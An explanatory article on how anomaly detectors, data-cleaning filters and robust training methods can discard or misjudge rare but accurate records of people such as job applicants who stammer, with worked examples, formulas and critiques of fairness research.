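# When AI systems treat atypical people as noise: anomaly detection, robust training and employment discrimination law

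## What does it mean for a system to treat a person as noise?

Anomaly detection is the automated search for records that do not fit the general pattern. Organisations use it in security, finance and healthcare. Engineers use related methods to clean the data from which AI models learn, by deleting records that look corrupted or giving them less influence. All these methods look for unusual records, some of which accurately describe unusual people. A system treats a person as noise when it discards or discounts such a record as if it carried no information. Courts have faced a similar problem for decades in employment discrimination law, where they have to decide when an employer may keep a rule that predicts well for most applicants but excludes someone who could do the job.

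In an invented example, an insurance company uses a recorded test to hire claims handlers. Applicants answer six questions aloud into a laptop, and software measures how long they wait before speaking, how long they pause and how fast they speak. Before the software scores the answers, a quality check compares these timings with those of 10,000 earlier recordings and rejects files that look damaged. This check is an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual each case is and flags those above a threshold.

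One applicant stammers. Her answers are good, but they contain silences of two or three seconds in the middle of words, and some syllables repeat four or five times. A dropped connection leaves similar silences, and a stuck audio buffer produces similar repeats. The check rejects her file, and she has to submit a new one, which has the same silences and repeats. After the third attempt, the system closes her application as incomplete without anyone having judged her answers.

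Melancon (2026) reports in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* that a growing number of firms use AI to screen applicants, including in first-round interviews. Speech systems rely on assumptions about pause length to decide when someone has finished speaking, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies. These assumptions suit typical adult conversation, so a person who pauses mid-sentence may be cut off. The survey notes that this puts the speaker at a disadvantage even if the system would have recognised every word.

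### One recording, four explanations

The applicant's recording is an outlier, meaning a data point that lies far from the pattern that fits most of the data, or that the pattern explains poorly. This definition doesn't specify a cause. But in Hawkins's classic definition, as *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) quotes it, outliers deviate so much as to "arouse suspicion that they were generated by a different process". The harm to the applicant begins when a system treats an unusual recording as a suspicious one.

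Noise is variation that carries no information about what one wants to measure. By that standard her pauses are probably noise, since they have little to do with how well she would handle a claim. A sensible system would ignore the pauses and keep the applicant, but this one drops her because of them.

The simplest possible explanation for such a recording is measurement error. If the microphone failed or the connection dropped, the file contains no information about the speaker, and a second recording will fix the problem.

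The file could also be an attack. Someone may have submitted a cloned voice or, if the company trains its next model on these files, planted examples to corrupt that model. The company should then refuse the file and investigate. Attacks and measurement errors are both contamination, meaning data that do not come from the population of interest.

Or the population may have changed. Suppose the company has begun to advertise through an association for people who stammer, and they now make up one applicant in ten instead of one in a hundred. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give a formal condition, which in simpler symbols is

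$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X, Y)$$

Here *X* is the input (the recording), *Y* is what the model predicts (success in the job), and the two sides give the probability of each combination of *X* and *Y* in training and in use. This is a subpopulation shift, because the same groups are present in training and in use but in different proportions. The company should update its model, though it would need many recordings to notice the change.

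The last possibility is that the recording is accurate, the applicant is honest, the population has not changed, and she is an unusual member of it. In that case, the company should keep her record and find a fair way to assess her.

Deleting the file is reasonable if the cause is a broken microphone or an attack, but it is a bad response in the other two cases. The timings may be identical in all four cases, and theorists have proved that it is not always possible to tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

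Research on detecting fake voices shows how easily the explanations are confused. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors of synthetic speech and measured their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector mislabels the same share of real speech as of synthetic speech. The mean was 5.29% on a standard benchmark with fluent speakers, and it rose to 36.31% when they replaced the fluent recordings with real speech from people who stammer. They concluded that the detectors are unfair to people with speech impairments.

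Their supplementary figures make that conclusion less secure. Five of the six detectors also did badly on recordings by ordinary volunteers, with equal error rates between 19% and 73% for American English speakers in their twenties, thirties and sixties. Three of the five did better on the stammering speech, which came from podcasts, than on those volunteers. Only Wav2Vec2-AASIST did well on the volunteers (about 2% to 4%) and clearly worse on stammering (18%). Accent had a similar effect on this detector, with an equal error rate 16 percentage points higher for South Asian women in their twenties than for Canadian women of the same age. These results provide some evidence of a specific problem with stammering, but recording conditions may account for much of the reported rise in error rates.

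A newer detector did better. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) tested it on speech from people of known age, gender, ethnicity, location and first language and found no sign of bias. The few real recordings it got wrong had markedly poorer sound. The speakers were not labelled for stammering, so the result does not settle the applicant's case. Poor audio and atypical speech can cause the same error, and an experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell which was responsible. The hiring software has much the same problem.

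### Where the filtering happens

Filtering protects a system against equipment faults, fraud, intrusion and deliberately corrupted data. A model that learns from broken or planted records can make errors that affect everyone who depends on it. Without filtering, a hiring test might score a silent recording as an answer or a cloned voice as a real candidate.

Engineers can filter at three points. Two of them belong to training, and a single formula covers both. To train a model *f* is, roughly, to search for the version that makes this average as small as possible:

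$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here ℓ measures the error on example *i*, and *w_i* is the weight of that example. In ordinary training every weight is 1.

Before training, an engineer may set some examples' weights to zero, which amounts to deleting them. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) says that practitioners often treat outlying data as "noise" and disregard it. Engineers may also delete data they don't find suspicious. Liu and colleagues discuss data pruning, in which researchers keep only a useful subset of a dataset so that training takes less computation. They note that the selected examples then amount to a sample from a different distribution. If the insurance company deletes every file that fails its quality check, its next model will learn from data that includes almost nobody who stammers.

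During training, the examples stay in the dataset but their weights change. Whether the engineer raises or lowers them depends on what she believes about the examples the model gets wrong. In Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice method, the engineer trains a simple first model, then gives the examples it misclassified more weight when training a second. That helps if those examples are rare but genuine cases. An engineer who fears corrupted labels or planted data would want to lower the weight of many of the same examples. If the applicant's recording got this far, it could count for five times as much as a typical one or for almost nothing, depending on what the engineer assumed before looking at the applicant's file.

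After training, a system in use can flag or refuse a live person, as the quality check does. Such systems often rely on timing. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) gives the examples of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, and online labour markets, where systems use the time someone takes on a task to judge whether the input is legitimate. A person who uses a screen reader, operates a computer with a switch because of a motor impairment, or reads slowly because of dyslexia may take an unusual amount of time to do legitimate work.

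When the deployed software refuses to score an applicant, this also affects later training. The company has no scored recording of her to train on, so the next version will be no better at scoring people who stammer.

### How a learned rule comes to misfit someone

The company could switch off its quality check and still fail the applicant, because the scoring model may give her the wrong score. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) call people data-driven exceptions when a rule learned from data gives the wrong answer for them, although it works well on average. They propose a legal right for such people and attribute part of the problem to reliance on averages, since most learning methods minimise average error and most performance measures report averages.

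An average can hide the problem. Suppose the scoring rule correctly scores 95% of 980 fluent applicants and 40% of 20 applicants who stammer. Its overall accuracy is 93.9%. If an engineer deletes the 20 as bad data, measured accuracy rises to 95%, even though the rule has not improved for anyone.

Cen and Raghavan describe four ways exceptions arise. The most familiar is sampling bias, where some kinds of people appear too rarely in the training data. For example, if a medical condition occurs only once in a dataset, the model may do poorly on the next patient who has it. If only three of the insurance company's 10,000 recordings are of people who stammer, sampling bias is at least part of the explanation, and more such recordings would help.

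More recordings might not help enough if the model has too little capacity, meaning it is too simple to express the real pattern. For example, a model might only be able to draw a straight line from longer pauses to lower scores. Among fluent speakers the line may be roughly right, since people who do not know the answer hesitate. Among people who stammer, pauses are a poor guide to knowledge. A single line cannot fit both groups, however many recordings the company collects, and its position will depend mostly on the larger group.

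The third cause is distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used on cases that differ from its training data. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a model trained on American criminal justice data and then applied to British cases, all of which look like exceptions. The same problem would arise if the company built its hiring test from recordings of call-centre staff, who had to speak rapidly, and then used it to hire people who mostly write letters. Even if the training data included many people who stammer, the test could still favour rapid speech, which the new job doesn't require.

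The remaining cause is missing information, which Cen and Raghavan call partial observability. A computer science department that admits graduate students only on their first degree and grades will turn away people whose relevant experience came later, because it never sees that experience. Suppose the hiring model receives only timings, and that of every 100 applicants with a certain pattern of long pauses, 90 do not know the answer and 10 know it and stammer. The most accurate prediction for that pattern is "does not know", which is right for the 90 and wrong for the 10. A larger model, or one trained on a million more recordings in the same proportions, would make the same prediction. Only another piece of information, such as a transcript of what the applicant said or a question about whether she stammers, would let the model distinguish the two groups.

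Missing information also complicates the definition of subpopulation shift. Liu and colleagues require the relation between input and outcome to stay fixed while the proportions of the groups change. But for a model that sees only timings, a change in the proportions also changes that relation. If the share of applicants who stammer grows, the 90 and 10 may become 50 and 50, and the same pauses then mean something different.

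Scarce data is therefore only one of several causes. Cen and Raghavan remark that if it were the only cause, exceptions would be fairly predictable and easy to handle. An engineer who assumes it is will keep collecting recordings when the system may instead need a richer model or one more question on the form.

### Statistical minorities and societal minorities

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, warn against conflating statistical minorities, which are cases that are rare in the data, with societal minorities, which are smaller, socially recognised groups of people. Designers of outlier detectors look for rare cases, hoping that rarity indicates risk, but members of small social groups are often rare in the data for reasons unrelated to risk.

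Statistical minorities only partly overlap with the groups that society recognises as minorities. Someone who submits every form at four in the morning is a statistical minority but belongs to no such group. Women are not rare, yet Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, recounts how advocates of feminist scholarship wanted sociologists to call them a "minority group" so that existing theories of discrimination would apply to them. Rarity also depends on where the data come from. By Wang's figures, American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of people in the United States and about 22% in Alaska. A detector fitted to national records could therefore flag a person whom a detector fitted to Alaskan records would pass.

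For many groups, then, a more balanced dataset is a partial remedy. Disabled people are a harder case, because they differ from one another as well as from the majority. Disability varies in type and severity and can change over time. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* points out that a dataset may not include enough people with any given type and severity for a model to find a pattern. Including them can also make the model more complex, so that it fits accidents of the data. Wang adds that disabled people may have more differences than similarities, with no single characteristic uniting them. Even among people who stammer, some fall silent, some repeat syllables, and some fill the gap with "um".

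*Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a technical guide from the government body Accessibility Standards Canada, concludes that even full proportional representation will not end the problem, because disabled people often remain far from the statistical average. Its example, which is close to the invented case, is a tool that picks applicants who resemble past successful employees. The guide says that such a tool will screen out disabled people. That is too strong, since a disability that leaves no trace in the measured data need not affect the result, but anyone whose disability does appear in the data is clearly at risk.

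Suppose 150 of 1,000 recordings come from disabled people, matching their share of the population, and that these are divided evenly among 50 combinations of condition and severity. Each combination then has three recordings. If the software rejects all three people who stammer and accepts the other 147, the pass rate for disabled applicants is 98%, so an auditor who checks them as a single group could miss the failure.

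## Why do anomaly detectors flag members of small groups more often?

Suppose an insurer runs an anomaly detector over the records of 10,000 customers to look for fraud, and 200 of the customers belong to a minority group. In each group, 1% have committed fraud, which is 2 people in the minority and 98 in the majority. The detector flags 500 customers, including 60 from the minority, so at least 58 of those 60 are innocent.

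A group's flag rate is the share of its members that a detector flags, and its base rate is the share that truly has the trait in question. Here the two groups have the same base rate, but the flag rate is 30% for the minority (60 of 200) and about 4.5% for the majority (440 of 9,800). Investigators will find fraud in at most 2 of the 60 flagged minority files, or 3%, but could find it in up to 22% of the flagged majority files. If the insurer had flagged 5% of each group, its list would have held 10 minority customers and 490 others, so the 50 extra minority files have displaced 50 from the majority. As Shekhar and colleagues point out, when investigators' time is limited, over-policing a minority means under-policing the majority.

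A detector can flag members of a minority more often even if it has no record of who belongs to that minority. Features such as a postcode partly reveal group membership, and each one adds another way for members of the minority to look unusual.

### How three detectors score a record

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the space around a record is with how crowded it is around the record's neighbours. Padmanabhan and Abraham (2021), in *FairLOF*, set out the calculation. The analyst chooses a number *k*, and the program finds each record's *k* nearest neighbours. The distance to the furthest of these is the record's *k*-distance. The program then works out a local density, which is one divided by an average distance to the neighbours:

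$$\text{density}(x) = 1 \Big/ \underset{x' \in N_k(x)}{\text{mean}} \max\{k\text{-distance}(x'),\, d(x, x')\}$$

Here *N_k(x)* is the set of neighbours and *d* is the distance between two records. The maximum keeps the result stable when two records almost coincide. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the record's own:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x' \in N_k(x)}\, \text{density}(x')}{\text{density}(x)}$$

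A score near 1 means that the area around the record is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means that the record's area is less crowded.

Group size matters here because of *k*. Suppose *k* is 20, and 12 customers form a tight cluster ten units away from the majority, whose *k*-distances are about one unit. Each customer in the cluster has only 11 companions, so their 20 nearest neighbours include 9 people from the majority. The customer's *k*-distance is therefore about ten, and their density is about 0.1. The 11 companions have the same low density, but the 9 majority neighbours have a density of about 1. The neighbours' average density is about 0.5, which is about five times the customer's own, so the score is about 5. If nine similar people became customers and the original 12 changed nothing, all 20 neighbours would come from inside the cluster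 and the score would fall to about 1.

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) prove that, in a simplified setting, LOF detects a cluster of similar outliers only if *k* is larger than the cluster. So an analyst who sets *k* high enough to catch a fraud ring of 12 will also flag an innocent community of 12 that lies equally far from everyone else.

An isolation forest works by making random cuts. The program draws a random sample of records, picks a feature and a threshold at random, and splits the sample in two. It keeps splitting the pieces until each record is alone, then repeats the whole process with new samples. Records that end up alone after few cuts get high scores:

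$$s(x) = 2^{-\,\text{average number of cuts}\,/\,c(n)}$$

The constant *c(n)* adjusts for the sample size *n*. For samples of 256, the default that Ding and colleagues used, *c(n)* is about 10.2. A record that takes an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that averages five cuts scores 0.71.

A sample of 256 from the insurer's 10,000 customers will contain about five members of the minority. If an early cut falls on a feature that differs between the groups, it may separate those five from everyone else. Two or three more cuts are then usually enough to isolate each of them, while isolating each of the 250 or so majority customers takes about ten more.

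An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Its outlier score is the squared difference between the record *x* and the rebuilt copy *G(x)*:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - G(x) \rVert^2$$

Training reduces the total of these errors over all records, so common patterns have more influence than rare ones. For example, a network might have room to learn just one more pattern. One pattern would lower the error of each of the 9,800 majority customers by 0.01, a total of 98. Another would lower the error of each of the 200 minority customers by 0.4, a total of 80. Training favours the first, although it barely changes anyone's score, and the network still reproduces the minority's records badly.

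Shekhar and colleagues isolated the effect of group size in a simulation. They started with two groups of equal size, then made one increasingly larger than the other. As the ratio grew, the smaller group's outlier scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's. The simulated records had only two features, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in an insurer's data.

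### Small groups that attract fewer flags

Padmanabhan and Abraham describe a dataset that is three-quarters male, with a distance measure that treats men and women as dissimilar. A woman who is an outlier will have many men among her neighbours, all of them some distance away, so she scores higher than an equally unusual man. But members of a small group can also be flagged less often. If designers adjust the distance measure to mix men and women evenly and overlook a smaller gender minority, that group can end up clustered so tightly in a corner of the data that LOF finds no outliers in it.

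Ding and colleagues studied such reversals systematically. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same base rate, either 5% or 10%. Each person had 15 features, of which five reflected group membership, five reflected the trait of interest and five were irrelevant. In one version the true outliers resembled one another, as members of a fraud ring might, and in the other they were scattered. The researchers then distorted one group's data in four ways, one at a time, and ran four detectors: LOF, isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD, which Shekhar and colleagues designed to flag groups at equal rates. The table shows the effect on the group whose data they distorted.

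| Distortion | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove up to 80% of the group at random | Fewer flags | Many more false alarms | More false alarms | Little change |
| Remove only the group's true outliers | Lower precision | Lower precision | Lower precision | Lower precision |
| Add noise to the group's measurements (scattered outliers) | More false alarms | More false alarms | More false alarms | More false alarms |
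| Give some members features typical of the other group | Many more false alarms | Slightly more false alarms | More false alarms | More false alarms |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are true outliers. No detector did best in every case. Noise did little harm when the true outliers formed a cluster, but it affected every detector when they were scattered, because other people with noisy records then looked much like the true outliers.

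In the first row, LOF and the isolation forest made opposite mistakes on the same data. Thinning out a group leaves its members further apart, so the isolation forest separates them more easily and flags too many. LOF compares each person only with their neighbours, who are now just as spread out, so the group's true outliers no longer look unusual and the other group gets more false alarms. This is consistent with the 12 customers who scored 5, because even at its smallest the thinned group had about 200 members, while LOF used 154 neighbours in that run with clustered outliers. Most people's neighbours could therefore still come from their own group.

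The last distortion simulates people hiding their group membership for fear of discrimination and altering related details to match. This breaks the group into many small clusters. LOF flagged more and more people in these clusters and eventually stopped flagging anyone from the other group. A group can be just as fragmented when everyone reports truthfully. Ding and colleagues cite "Asian" and "Hispanic", broad labels that cover many distinct populations. Disabled people also differ greatly from one another, so their data may well show the same pattern.

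This is why the researchers conclude that unfair outlier detection is more than a problem of bad data. Each distortion can make one group more spread out, more varied or more fragmented than another, or give it a different base rate, but groups can also differ in these ways in accurate data. In 2011 Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names because they assumed the names were fake. Ding and colleagues suggest that this could discriminate because African first names are especially varied. That could happen even if every name in the data were correct. They also prove, for simplified cases, that detectors can treat two groups of equal size and equal base rate differently just because one is more spread out. An isolation forest is then more likely to make its cuts among that group's members, while LOF tends to give higher scores to the outliers of the denser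 group.

The argument convincingly explains how unfairness can arise, but it doesn't establish how often it arises this way. All the data were simulated, with simple distributions and one distortion at a time. The researchers also chose each detector's settings using the true labels. An insurer would not have those labels, so its detector could do worse.

### Five requirements that cannot all hold

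Before building FairOD, Shekhar and colleagues listed five properties they wanted in a fair detector. In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means a person truly has the trait, *O* = 1 means the detector flags the person, *X* is the person's record, and *G* is the person's group, either *a* (the majority) or *b* (the minority).

The first is detection effectiveness. Fraud should be more common among flagged customers than among customers in general, since otherwise the insurer might as well pick names at random:

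$$P(Y=1 \mid O=1) > P(Y=1)$$

The second is treatment parity, which means that knowing someone's group makes no difference to the decision once the detector has the record:

$$P(O=1 \mid X) = P(O=1 \mid X, G=v) \quad \text{for each group } v$$

Statistical parity requires equal flag rates:

$$P(O=1 \mid G=a) = P(O=1 \mid G=b)$$

Group fidelity requires the detector to catch the same share of true cases in each group:

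$$P(O=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(O=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

The last is base rate preservation. Investigators' findings often become training data for a later model, so ideally the trait would be as common among a group's flagged members as in the group as a whole:

$$P(Y=1 \mid O=1, G=v) = P(Y=1 \mid G=v) \quad \text{for each group } v$$

Shekhar and colleagues prove that a detector with effective detection and equal flag rates cannot also preserve base rates. The proof begins by splitting the share of true cases among flagged people by group:

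$$P(Y=1 \mid O=1) = \sum_{v} P(G=v \mid O=1)\, P(Y=1 \mid O=1, G=v)$$

If flag rates are equal, each group's share of the flagged list equals its share of the population, so *P(G=v | O=1)* becomes *P(G=v)*. If base rates are also preserved, the last term becomes *P(Y=1 | G=v)*. The sum is then *P(Y=1)*, the overall base rate, which contradicts the requirement that flagged people include a higher proportion of true cases than the population does. In the insurer's case, a list of 10 minority and 490 majority customers that preserved base rates would contain on average 0.1 minority and 4.9 majority fraudsters, or 5 in 500, which is no better than selecting customers at random.

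The conflict is a weaker argument against equal flag rates than it might seem, because useful detection alone rules out preserving base rates. When both groups have a base rate of 1%, any list that preserves base rates contains 1% fraudsters, the same share as among all customers, whatever its mix of groups. An insurer building later models therefore cannot treat the fraud rate among flagged customers as an estimate of the rate among all customers. In a second proof, Shekhar and colleagues show that even if the detector preserves only the ratio between the groups' base rates, the flagged list overstates the base rate of every group.

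One weakness of equal flag rates is that a detector can achieve them by flagging people at random. Shekhar and colleagues call this "laziness", and it can affect one group alone. Suppose the insurer flags 490 majority customers on good evidence, catching 80 of the 98 fraudsters, but picks 10 minority customers at random. Both flag rates are 5%, but the random picks will usually miss both of the minority's fraudsters and leave ten innocent people facing an investigation. Equal flag rates also leave the total number of false accusations high. With 500 flags and only 100 fraudsters among the 10,000 customers, the insurer will flag at least 400 innocent people however it divides the flags between the groups.

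### Detectors that aim for equal treatment

Group fidelity would penalise the lottery, but a detector that learns from unlabelled data cannot check it, since nobody knows who the true cases are. FairOD uses a substitute. It starts from an ordinary autoencoder and assumes that this base detector ranks people correctly within each group, even if it compares the groups unfairly. Training then minimises a sum of three terms:

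$$L = \alpha L_{\text{rebuild}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{parity}} + \gamma L_{\text{ranking}}$$

The first term is the usual error in rebuilding records. The second measures the correlation between outlier scores and group membership, and the third grows when the top of a group's ranking differs from the base detector's. The constants *α* and *γ* set the balance among the three terms. FairOD requires data on group membership only during training, since using it to decide a case can amount to disparate treatment.

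Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on four real and two synthetic datasets, most with one group four times as large as the other. On average, FairOD scored nine times as high as the base detector on equality of flag rates and was about as accurate. When they removed the ranking term, flag rates usually stayed close to equal but the ranking within groups got worse, as they had predicted. FairOD still depends on the base detector's ranking, so if the minority customers with the most unusual records are innocent, it will flag fewer minority customers but still choose the wrong ones.

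FairLOF, the method of Padmanabhan and Abraham, adjusts the distances in LOF instead. Where a group is over-represented among outliers, the program multiplies each member's *k*-distance by

$$1 - \lambda \, W \, D \, V$$

and makes a similar correction to the distances between members of different groups. The analyst chooses the overall strength *λ*, between 0 and 1. *V* is the share of a person's neighbours who belong to other groups, *D* is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to the person's own group, and *W* grows with the imbalance in ordinary LOF's results. The method needs each person's group when it calculates the score, which FairOD avoids.

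The factor *D* has the awkward effect of giving the smallest groups the smallest correction. Padmanabhan and Abraham include it because members of very small groups have mostly outsiders as neighbours, and *V* alone would give them a very large correction. But for a group that makes up 2% of the data, *D* is 0.02. With *λ* at its maximum and *W* at 0.2, the *k*-distance shrinks by at most 0.4%, compared with up to 5% for a group that makes up a quarter of the data.

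A more recent method, FairAD, comes from Xiao, Tang and Fan (2025), in *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection*. (Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, gave a different method the same name.) Xiao and colleagues consider detectors that train only on normal records, and they begin with what such a detector can promise. Without further assumptions it cannot guarantee equal flag rates or group fidelity, because both depend on anomalous records that it has never seen. At most it can guarantee equal false alarm rates:

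$$P(O=1 \mid Y=0, G=a) = P(O=1 \mid Y=0, G=b)$$

This may be the guarantee that matters most to innocent people. In the insurer's example, the false alarm rate is at least 29% in the minority (58 of 198 innocent people) and at most 4.5% in the majority.

Xiao and colleagues assume that a detector can learn from normal data how to score anomalies, and that fairness on normal data carries over to anomalies. If *E* is the gap between groups on the normal training records, they assume that the gap on unseen anomalies is at most *μE*, where *μ* is a small constant. They make a similar assumption for normal and anomalous records together. They defend these assumptions by noting that anomalies often develop gradually from normal cases, as when a valve slowly blocks or a bearing deforms. It is less obvious that fraud in a minority community develops from that community's ordinary behaviour in the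 same way as it does in the majority.

FairAD trains a neural network to map each group's normal records onto the same compact, bell-shaped distribution. A record's anomaly score is its distance from the centre of that distribution. If the mapping succeeds, normal members of every group are spread around the centre in the same way, so any threshold flags the same share of normal members in each group. Each group has its own term in the training objective, which should prevent a large group from outweighing a small one.

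Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a random anomalous record gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. They measured unfairness by the gap between the groups' flag rates, averaged over all thresholds. On census data with four men for every woman, the main version of FairAD reached 69% accuracy with a gap of 1.7 percentage points. FairOD reached 58% with a gap of 14.4 points, and LOF reached 59% with a gap of 25.3 points. On criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, with a similar imbalance between Black and white defendants, FairAD was again more accurate than FairOD (67% against 59%), but both had gaps of a little over 5 points.

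The gap between groups' flag rates can be larger at the threshold an organisation chooses than on average over all thresholds. Xiao and colleagues set the threshold to flag a tenth of the training records. On COMPAS, FairAD then flagged one racial group at only about 68% of the other's rate. For FairOD the figure was 79%, but FairOD was much less accurate.

The tests also don't closely resemble real anomaly detection. In the census data, a person counts as anomalous for earning more than $50,000, and in a set of celebrity photographs, for having a plain face. The smaller group made up at least a fifth of the training records in the four main datasets, far more than the insurer's 2%. Someone also has to decide which records are normal enough to train on. If an earlier filter has removed everyone who stammers, FairAD has no records from which to learn that their speech is normal.

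### Fair to each group, unfair to combinations

A detector can flag every listed group at the same rate and still flag some combinations of those groups more often than others. Suppose 400 people are divided equally into younger women, younger men, older women and older men, and a detector flags 20 younger women, 20 older men and nobody else. The flag rate is 10% for women, men, younger people and older people, but it is 20% for younger women and older men, and zero for younger men and older women.

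*Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (Davidson and Ravi, 2025) looked for such cases in the output of a detector that Davidson had helped to design. *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (Zhang and Davidson, 2020) had added a second network to Deep SVDD, a detector that scores records by their distance from a central point. The second network predicts each person's group from the detector's internal representation, and the detector is trained to make those predictions fail. Davidson and Ravi ran the ordinary and fair versions on 50,000 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, which they coded as 68 groups. They counted a group as treated unfairly if its balance between flagged and normal people was more than 20% away from the ideal.

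The fair version showed no sign of unfairness towards any single group, but it did worse than the ordinary detector on combinations of groups. The share of two-way combinations treated unfairly rose from 39% to 48%, and of three-way combinations from 49% to 64%. Black, Asian and Hispanic men were among the groups furthest from the ideal balance. Davidson and Ravi also weighted each flag by the scrutiny it would bring, which was greater for higher outlier scores. On that measure the increases were larger, from 37% to 59% for two-way combinations and from 53% to 78% for three-way ones.

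Many of the attributes behind these percentages, such as bushy eyebrows and glasses, are not legally or socially protected. Combinations that few people share can also miss the 20% limit by chance. If a detector flags 5% of people, it should flag two in a group of 40, so flagging one or three misses by 50%. But chance affects both versions of the detector, so it does not readily explain why the fair version did worse on every comparison. The study covers one fair detector and one set of photographs, and other methods may behave differently.

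Shekhar and colleagues warn that FairOD, which can handle several characteristics by adding a parity term for each, may still treat combinations of them unfairly. They chose not to make every combination a separate group, because many would be too small for stable training. With 40 yes-or-no attributes there are more than a trillion full combinations, so among 50,000 photographs almost all combinations are empty, and many of the others contain one person. The flag rate of a group of one is either 0% or 100%, and comparing it with another group's rate doesn't show whether the detector was right to flag that person.

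## What do poisoning defences and robust training do to rare but correct examples?

When an anomaly detector flags a customer, an investigator can review the case and clear the person. Engineers use similar scores to decide which examples a model should learn from, but usually nobody reviews the flagged examples. The person behind a deleted record is unlikely to find out, and the harm falls on similar people who later get worse predictions.

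Robust training is designed to limit the harm that bad data or changed conditions do to a model. Engineers give less weight to examples the model fits badly when they are guarding against bad data, and more weight when they are guarding against changed conditions.

### Opposite weights for the same losses

The loss on an example measures how badly the model fits it. Suppose the insurance company trains its scoring model on ten recordings. Eight come from fluent speakers and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The ninth comes from a strong applicant who stammers, and its loss is 2.0. The tenth has a loss of 3.0 because a clerk entered the wrong score. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce the average of all ten losses, which is 0.7.

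Trimmed-loss training, an outlier-robust method, leaves out the *k* examples with the largest losses. If ℓ₍₁₎ is the largest loss, ℓ₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\ell_{(j)}$$

With *k* = 2, this is the average for the eight fluent speakers, 0.25. The clerk's mistake can no longer affect the model, but the model could now give every applicant who stammers the wrong score without making its training objective worse.

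Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the average loss under the most unfavourable reweighting of the training data:

$$\max_{Q \text{ near } P}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]$$

Here *P* gives every example its ordinary weight, *Q* is a reweighted version, and the engineer decides how far *Q* may depart from *P*. In a common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), this works out as the average of the *m* largest losses:

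$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_{(j)}$$

With *m* = 3, the model trains on the losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.6, which average about 1.87. Each of these three recordings gets more than three times its ordinary weight, and the other seven get none.

CVaR can protect groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up at least 30% of the examples, its average loss cannot exceed the average over the 30% of examples with the highest loss, so keeping that average low guarantees a low average for the group. To give the same guarantee to a group of 1%, the engineer has to train on the 1% of examples with the highest loss, which also tend to include many mislabelled ones.

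Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, combined the two approaches. Their method leaves out the *k* largest losses, as trimming does, and then averages the next *m*, as CVaR does:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=k+1}^{k+m}\ell_{(j)}$$

The table shows how much each method counts each recording, relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Eight fluent speakers | Applicant who stammers | Recording with the wrong score |
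|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed loss (*k* = 2) | 1.25 each | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR (*m* = 3) | 3.33 for one, 0 for seven | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| DORO (*k* = 1, *m* = 3) | 3.33 for two, 0 for six | 3.33 | 0 |

DORO does what the company would want here only because the wrong score has the larger loss. If the applicant's loss were 3.0 and the wrong score's loss were 2.0, DORO would ignore the applicant and more than triple the weight of the wrong score.

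### Deleting a fifth of the COMPAS data

Zhai and colleagues designed DORO because DRO had performed badly on real data. In one test, they used COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. With the original 5,049 training cases, two versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served of four overlapping groups (white people, people of other races, men and women). Their accuracy also fluctuated sharply during training.

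The researchers suspected that outliers were the problem. They trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 cases it fitted worst, and repeated this with a new model on the remaining cases. After five rounds they had deleted 1,000 cases, about a fifth of the data, and both versions of DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO again became much less accurate and less stable, while ordinary training became only slightly worse.

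This is good evidence that badly fitted cases destabilise DRO, but it doesn't show that the 1,000 deleted cases were errors. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may delete good cases and miss bad ones, and they do not break down the deleted cases by race or sex in their main text. Ordinary training produced a model that predicted only about 69% of test cases correctly, so the deleted cases could easily be mostly accurate records of data-driven exceptions, such as a man with a long criminal record who did not reoffend.

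DORO selects which examples to leave out separately for each small batch, so an example left out early in training can still be used later. On COMPAS it made little difference to worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any group. The two versions of DORO reached 69.1% and 69.2%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training and 67.3% to 68.2% for DRO. The gain was larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Worst-group accuracy there was 54% with ordinary training, 66% with CVaR and 72% with the CVaR version of DORO.

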